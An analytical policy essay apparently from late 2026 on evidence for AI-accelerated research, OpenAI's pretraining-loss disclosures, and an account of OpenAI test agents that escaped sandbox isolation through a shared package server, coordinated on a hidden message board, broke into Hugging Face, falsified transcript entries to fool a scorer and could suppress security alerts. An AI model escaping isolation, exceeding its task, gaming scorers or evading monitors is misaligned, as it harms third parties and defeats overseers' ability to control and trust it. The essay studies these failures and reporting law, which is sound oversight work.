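In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

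METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as going further after reading its assessment and Anthropic's policy, saying it looked as though Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

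Her reading is reasonable, but a strict judge could disagree because of the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, and according to Infobae, METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 20% faster, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. So even the evaluator with the best access had an estimate that could be above or below the threshold.

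METR's evidence is clearer on the policy's separate test of whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them rather than contributing fully autonomously, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its status under the policy.

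### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published one kind of evidence that developers normally keep secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining *loss* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would always give that token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the "log-perplexity" that OpenAI reports is the loss itself. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, reversing the formula gives a typical probability for the correct token.

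| Model | Loss | Typical probability, e^(−loss) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences matter more than their size suggests, because each prediction draws on everything the model has learned. OpenAI measures these differences on a snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training.

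In a footnote, OpenAI points to "a steep acceleration in 2026" on its chart. The size of the acceleration depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. For example, if loss fell by 0.12 in a year, that would be 12 times the pace of a period when it fell by 0.01 a year, but four times the pace of one when it fell by 0.03 a year.

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, while GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. A line through GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would be nearly flat, so almost any later improvement would look many times faster. A line through GPT-4.5 would make the acceleration look smaller.

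Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may also explain part of the flat stretch. If the new method represents the same code with 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and loss per token rises by about 11% even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the figures could understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

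Even if the acceleration is as steep as it looks, the chart does not show that AI caused it, because a bigger data centre could have produced the same losses. In the same footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models. To check this, a researcher would need the computing used for each model, the dates of the main discoveries and a record of who or what made them.

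Before November, outsiders could not have done even the first part of this analysis. They could test finished products, but post-training and longer reasoning also improve those. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower pretraining loss, so products could improve greatly from 2023 to 2025 while loss barely moved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no equivalent figures are available from other companies.

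Pachocki wants to use the measure as a trigger. Developers would agree not to exceed a level set by loss and other measurements until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no initial limit or date, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Applying such a limit across companies would require a common set of text that no company had trained on and a correction for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. OpenAI's private code could not serve as that text unless OpenAI shared it.

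### Risks from models used only inside a company

Internal models can cause harm before the public knows they exist. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Judging the risk requires knowing which models a company uses, what systems its agents can change, and how much of the agents' work is never reviewed by a person.

METR tested whether several companies would provide such facts to an outsider. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and METR also used a questionnaire about internal use. METR says that no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions,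 apart from exceptions marked in the report.

Readers can therefore check more of METR's reasoning in the pilot than in its later study of Anthropic, probably because research speed is more commercially sensitive than the behaviour of a company's agents. But the pilot was voluntary and covered only one month, from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic alone finished training three more internal models between July and October.

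SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing.

The office receives the developer's summary but not the test scores, transcripts or interviews behind it. The two versions of Anthropic's August report show how much a summary can leave out. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarized the central estimate but omitted the company's view that the true figure might well be above two.

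A summary could also be accurate without mentioning research speed. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Doubling the pace of research is not in itself a catastrophic risk under that definition. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might have crossed the company's threshold. A summary that covered only the low risk would comply with the law, but the state would not learn from it that the threshold might have been crossed.

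## Activity records and the Hugging Face intrusion

When a trigger depends on an event, someone has to establish what a model did. The best evidence is usually the computer records made at the time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's systems had recorded most of the agents' actions and reasoning, but the company did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended.

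### What the records contain

An AI agent works by reasoning in text and making *tool calls*, which are requests to run a command, open a web page or change a file. A transcript contains the reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, along with the tool calls and their results. The surrounding computers produce other records. Network logs list which machines exchanged data, and identity logs list the accounts and credentials that programs used. Monitoring software searches these records and sends an alert when it finds something unusual.

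Different records can give different impressions of the same event. Hugging Face had its own platform logs and some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had used as a base. The company's forensic summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI had set them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write up the investigation, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

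*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined transcripts with the agents' raw chain of thought for METR and Redwood Research. It found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer into accepting those answers as legitimate. It also found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

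Someone who saw only the commands might conclude that the agents had misunderstood their limits, and respond by writing clearer instructions. The reasoning shows that agents carried on after noticing that they lacked permission, which is a stronger reason to stop the run.

Whatever the records contain, a decision-maker needs five things from them.

| Property | What the decision-maker needs |
|---|---|
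| Coverage | Records from everywhere the model can act, and a person or monitor that reads them |
| Retention | Records that still exist when someone realises they matter |
| Integrity | Good reason to believe that no model or person has altered the records |
| Attribution | A link from each action to a particular model and run |
| Delivery | A warning that reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the work |

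### Who knew what

OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers. For these tests, it gave them no direct internet access or way to communicate with one another. But they could all reach Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. From May, agents used Artifactory as a message board and found ways to reach the internet through it. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

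| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | Saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced a network alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory, and took the server offline |
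| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Suffered the intrusion, detected it and cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that AI agents had broken in, without knowing which model they used |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Investigated an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
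| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Found evidence that they were investigating the same intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public that its models were responsible |

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

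### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The team that noticed the problem in late May had seen agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet, the two behaviours that later led to the intrusion. OpenAI's published accounts do not identify the team or whom it told.

Software raised the 27 June alert after detecting a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff still let the evaluation continue.

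A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so to tell whether an alert signals a problem, staff need to compare what the agents did with what the test allowed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target program. Scanning OpenAI's network clearly went beyond those instructions. Readers cannot check the exact wording because OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

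By 5 July the problem was more obvious. The agents had overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They revoked credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online the next day. But OpenAI admits that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

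Other people at OpenAI already had that information. A team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. The leaders, who didn't know this, could reasonably see the problem as a security flaw in one server that engineers could repair. Had they known, they could have asked why agents in separate runs kept getting around their isolation, and whether the repair would stop the agents from doing so.

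The repair soon failed. The earliest run in the dataset that METR and Redwood Research studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first renewed internet access to 00:06 on 8 July.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the staff unfairly, since a stray message between two agents in May would not have been an obvious reason to halt a company's research. The decision of 27 June is harder to defend, because the responders had identified both the message board and the route to other machines. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, uses the words "should have" instead.

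CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state attorney general's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Even on 19 July, responders took more than five hours to act. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, agents began using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems at 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI's later 30-minute pause rule might have prevented the agents from reading the secrets, but it applies only to the most severe alerts, and this alert initially concerned only unusual use of accounts.

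### The monitors that were not running

In July, OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI said they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had stored the agents' reasoning, and investigators later read it, but nothing was checking it as the agents produced it.

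OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on 11 July, so the alert would have come on 10 July or earlier. That might have protected Hugging Face but not necessarily others, because agents had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, by the morning of 9 July.

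The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it comes from a test OpenAI itself ran after the event. The company says it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at finding this kind of behaviour in old runs. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, the result is better evidence of how well it would catch a repeat of the July intrusion than of how it would handle something new. OpenAI also does not give a false alarm rate, which partly determines whether staff would take an alert seriously.

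An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff received a genuine alert, correctly identified its cause and let the test continue. The newer pause rule would probably have changed that decision if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. An alert is not a false positive just because staff trace it to a real evaluation.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. These rules close the monitoring gap that mattered in July, but someone still has to judge whether a new model has reached the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a group of models below that level could also do damage.

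Gaps in coverage also make it hard to count incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these self-reported incidents may have been minor, but the true number could be higher, because OpenAI can count only the cases it recorded and then found. A developer with weaker monitoring might report fewer incidents and look safer.

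### Connecting the actions to a model

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) shows that a victim can know a lot about an attack without knowing who is responsible. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had worked out how the attackers got in and which credentials they took. It did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether it ran on a developer's servers or the attacker's computers.

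OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it had transcripts that described the attack but no one there had connected them with the damage at Hugging Face. It made the connection partly by luck. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack.

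The two companies then compared their other evidence. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account in its investigation. If the agents had not left the credentials where OpenAI could find them, the companies might have taken much longer to discover the link. Their contact on 17 July had not revealed it, because OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim.

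Attribution was also difficult inside OpenAI. Many research runs shared a credential for Artifactory, so investigators could not reliably tell from the server's identity records alone which agent had done what. They had to search the transcripts for the action that had produced a given message. Wijk and colleagues estimate that an unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

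OpenAI also changed its public description of the main model. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers might soon use it. A week later, the company said it was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. Someone judging a trigger would therefore need to consider the risks of internal deployment rather than an approaching release decision.

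### How good the records were for outside investigators

The team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, under terms that limited its main questions to the intrusion. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. A sample chosen that way cannot show how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The team substantially expanded and revised its report as it received more data.

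To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But many transcripts had pieces missing, so together they covered a little over 90% of that activity. If the 90% figure rests on the sample alone, its margin of error is about six percentage points.

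The missing 10% of records would not change the conclusion that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. But the investigators would need almost all the records to rule out a single rare action, such as an agent successfully erasing its tracks. Even if the gaps were random, an action that happened once would have about a one-in-ten chance of being in the missing records.

The gaps were probably not random. Some came from resets of the agents' virtual computers, which wiped recent activity. Some agents tried to cause these resets deliberately, though the investigators saw no sign that they succeeded. Other transcripts seem to end early. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which process it was or what the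 agents would have done next.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They included only an approximate start and end for each run, and some runs lasted for days. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were accurate enough to show activity rising and falling by the hour, but they are weaker evidence of which of two agents acted first when their actions were only minutes apart.

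Missing records also limited the investigation. Rebuilding Artifactory on 6 July cleared the earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, and it can quote a message from 12 May, so some early evidence survived. But the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had not missed any critical steps. OpenAI copied the July messages on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster that held them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

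OpenAI had also locked away the main model, which was a sensible way to contain it just after it had attacked two companies' systems. But this meant the investigators could not test the model, including with the kind of replay that researchers used to study Mythos 5.

### Falsified records and an unreliable analyst

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified entries. The agents falsified them to deceive the automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would check their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments with falsification, and no case of an agent using it to hide a large part of its work. But more skilful falsification would have been harder to find, and their automated search missed at least one agent that had tampered with its record.

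OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, the outside investigators found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from those transcripts, or if the company was describing a different set of attempts. The report does not explain which. Until OpenAI does, a decision-maker should check any tool result in a transcript against a log that the agent could not reach before treating it as genuine.

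The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on what they write there. The finding is encouraging for anyone who monitors OpenAI's models by reading their reasoning.

An agent that controls the monitoring system can hide its activity without falsifying any records. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said in October it had found that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The computers that store records and send alerts therefore need to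 be separate from those the agents can use.

The last weakness was in the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to rely on the model's conclusions.

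GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen access to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

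Their broad account is still credible because Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's own investigation support much of it. Their findings about motives depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's choice of passages and should carry less weight. A second model from another developer, working separately on the same transcripts, could have revealed some of the errors. People could not have read the material in six days without AI help.

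Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable, or *open-weight*, model. OpenAI's investigators ran into similar blocks until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters. Anyone who may have to judge an incident quickly needs to arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

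### Records of ordinary use

In July, OpenAI owned the model, the computers it ran on and most of the logs. It had little reason to worry about privacy, because the agents were taking a test rather than handling customers' conversations. When customers use a model, the records are often less complete, and there are better reasons to limit them.

Many developers promise to delete customers' data after a fixed period, and some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer stores almost nothing. These promises protect medical questions, legal advice and trade secrets, but they also limit the time available to notice a problem. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion 55 days after a team first saw the warning signs. Under a 30-day deletion policy, the records from 26 May would have disappeared by 25 June, two days before the next alert. Once a developer suspects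 an account, it can stop deleting that account's records, but it cannot recover those already deleted.

Customers may also hold part of the evidence. Suppose a bank runs an agent on its own computers and pays a developer for access to the model. The developer can see the tool calls the model requests and whatever results the bank's software sends back. The bank has the network and identity logs, which record what the agent changed, but it may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the agent damages a third company's systems, an investigator may need records from the developer, the bank and the victim.

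The developer of an open-weight model may have no records of how it was used. Hugging Face valued this privacy when it used GLM-5.2, because using the model didn't send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside its own systems. An attacker would have the same privacy. If the agents in July had been running on a downloaded model, Hugging Face could have cut them off just as quickly, but no company would have had transcripts to match against its logs. Investigators would have had only the victims' records and whatever they could recover from the attacker's computers.

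### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring is most effective, and most intrusive, when it covers everything. The burden depends heavily on whose activity is monitored. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. If a developer uses it on 20,000 test runs, it will raise about 20 false alarms. At half an hour each, staff could investigate them all in ten hours of work, without reading anything a customer wrote.

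Now suppose the developer uses the same monitor on 10 million customer conversations, of which 20 are dangerous. The monitor will correctly flag 18 of these and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Staff who open every flagged conversation will read more than 500 harmless ones for each dangerous one they find.

Safer products make this ratio worse. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, its models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If misconduct is 100 times rarer and the monitor is no more accurate, almost every alert will be false.

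That is a strong case for monitoring all internal tests of capable models and monitoring customers' use more selectively. For example, a developer could run a second automated check on each alert and show staff only the relevant passage. It could reserve closer monitoring for agents that run for days or can change outside systems, which can do the most damage before anyone notices.

Internal records need protection too. Transcripts of the July attack contain another company's credentials and private data, so storing them carelessly could cause a second breach. Employees who use coding agents may also object if their employer keeps and reads everything they type.

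A developer could delete the text of most conversations fairly soon but keep a basic log of accounts, times and outside servers for longer. The server name and outside account that helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations are the kind of information such a log would contain. But a basic log would not have shown why the agents attacked, because that evidence was in their reasoning.

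## What incident reporting laws require someone to know

A developer with complete activity records still has to decide whether the law requires it to report what they show. California, New York and Illinois have each created a duty to report *critical safety incidents*, and the EU AI Act has created one for *serious incidents*. The definitions of these incidents combine facts about the model, which the developer usually has, with facts about harm, which it often lacks.

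### Critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One involves a model's *weights*, the parameters it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer knowing.

| Kind | What must have happened | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies the weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
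| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm on a catastrophic scale |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | None |

Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

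A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

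An assessor needs to know more than the number of victims. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the assessor must find out whether similar information was publicly available from a source other than an AI model, because the law excludes risks from such information. If a model carried out a cyberattack, the assessor needs to know how closely anyone was supervising it.

The harm requirements leave large gaps. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and sold them to a hostile government, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes thefts leading only to property damage, but it helps determine which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

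The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopt the same four categories. The earlier text of New York's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, was broader and included the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events did not have to injure anyone, but they did have to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

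### When the deadline starts

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from the incident must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not define discovery, and a legal commentary on Mondaq advises companies to choose their own definition.

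A company might discover an incident when an engineer first sees something wrong, or only when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition. Suppose the escape of OpenAI's agents from isolation had been reportable. If OpenAI discovered it on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the agents, the report would have been due by 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when the two companies connected their investigations, it would have been due by 4 August.

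A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't limit how long detection can take. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July during testing. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police objected to a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. If the event had been reportable in California, Anthropic could still have met the 15-day deadline.

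From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours, and both give more guidance on when the period starts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts it when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, but does not specify which applies if the two dates differ. The sensible reading is the earlier date, since otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its determination. Illinois avoids this problem by using only the reasonable-belief test. Both states keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

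The reasonable belief must still concern an event that fits one of the four categories. An engineer may know exactly what a model did without realising that it fits any of them, so the people who read the logs need to know the definitions or have quick access to someone who does.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. For high-risk AI systems, the Act sets reporting deadlines of two, ten or 15 days depending on severity, as the guide *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)* explains. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can instead follow the Code of Practice (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which adds a five-day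 deadline for cybersecurity incidents.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

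The period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The duty also applies if the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, so the developer does not need proof.

The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. If the developer doesn't yet know some of this, it records the gap. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report with an analysis of the causes. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

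The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches may apply to fewer breaches than it appears to. The Act has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also caused one of the harms in the Act. The AI Office could reply that the five-day deadline would then have little purpose, because other deadlines would already cover most breaches that caused those harms.

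### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the American definition to the intrusion within weeks of its disclosure. It excluded the three categories that require harm, because nobody had died or been injured and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. That left the deception category, which requires three elements.

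The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had falsified entries in their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI said the attempts it observed did not affect its monitors' logs. That may not matter legally, because SB 53 covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring and does not expressly require the deception to succeed. OpenAI could still argue that a test scorer is not part of its "controls or monitoring".

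SB 53 doesn't define deception. The EU Code defines it as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", including to evade oversight. Under that definition, whoever judges the incident would need to know what the agents' messages and records led people to believe. A secret message board would not necessarily count as deception, since hiding a conversation is different from giving someone false information.

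The second element, that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it, was arguably met. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it was meant to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception.

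The hardest element to establish is that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. But the harm was small, and Arnold and Llerena considered the intrusion far from an event that could kill dozens of people or destroy $1 billion of property. Someone who disagreed would have to show that similar agents could plausibly do damage on that scale, for example by attacking a payment network.

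SB 53 also does not specify the baseline for judging whether risk has increased. If the baseline is the risk from earlier models, the person judging needs evidence that the new ones are more dangerous. If it is the level of risk OpenAI believed existed before July, discovering that its agents would attack another company might be enough.

Suppose that a lawyer puts the chance of proving deception at 80%, the chance that the test exclusion does not apply at 90%, and the chance of proving increased catastrophic risk at 30%. If these are independent, the chance that all three elements are present is:

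0.80 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 22%

The lawyer could be confident about two of the three elements and still advise the company that it probably has no duty to report.

Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings on falsified records. Those findings would bear directly on deception but would not by themselves establish increased catastrophic risk, so the state could have reached the same conclusion after seeing them.

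Under the EU Code's five-day rule for cyberattacks, a developer that learned on 20 July that its model was involved would have had until 25 July to report. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear from this statement whether those authorities included the EU's AI Office. The European Commission could not yet enforce the relevant rules in July.

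### Needing the facts before making the report

Arnold and Llerena object to the American definition mainly because it is circular. Governments require incident reports to learn whether an event shows a new danger. But under the deception category, a developer has to report an event only if it is already known to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, the public did not have the details needed to answer that question about the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard it was to escape the agents' isolated environment, what prompts and incentives OpenAI had given the agents, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and how much effort it took to stop them. OpenAI and the outside investigators voluntarily answered some of these questions in August, though OpenAI did not publish the prompt. Even if SB 53 had applied, the short statement it requires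 might not have answered any of these questions.

The objection is weaker for the developer than for the state. OpenAI had the prompts, the transcripts and the design of the test environment, so it could investigate the legal question without filing a report first. The state could not check a decision not to report, because the facts it needed would have been in the unfiled report.

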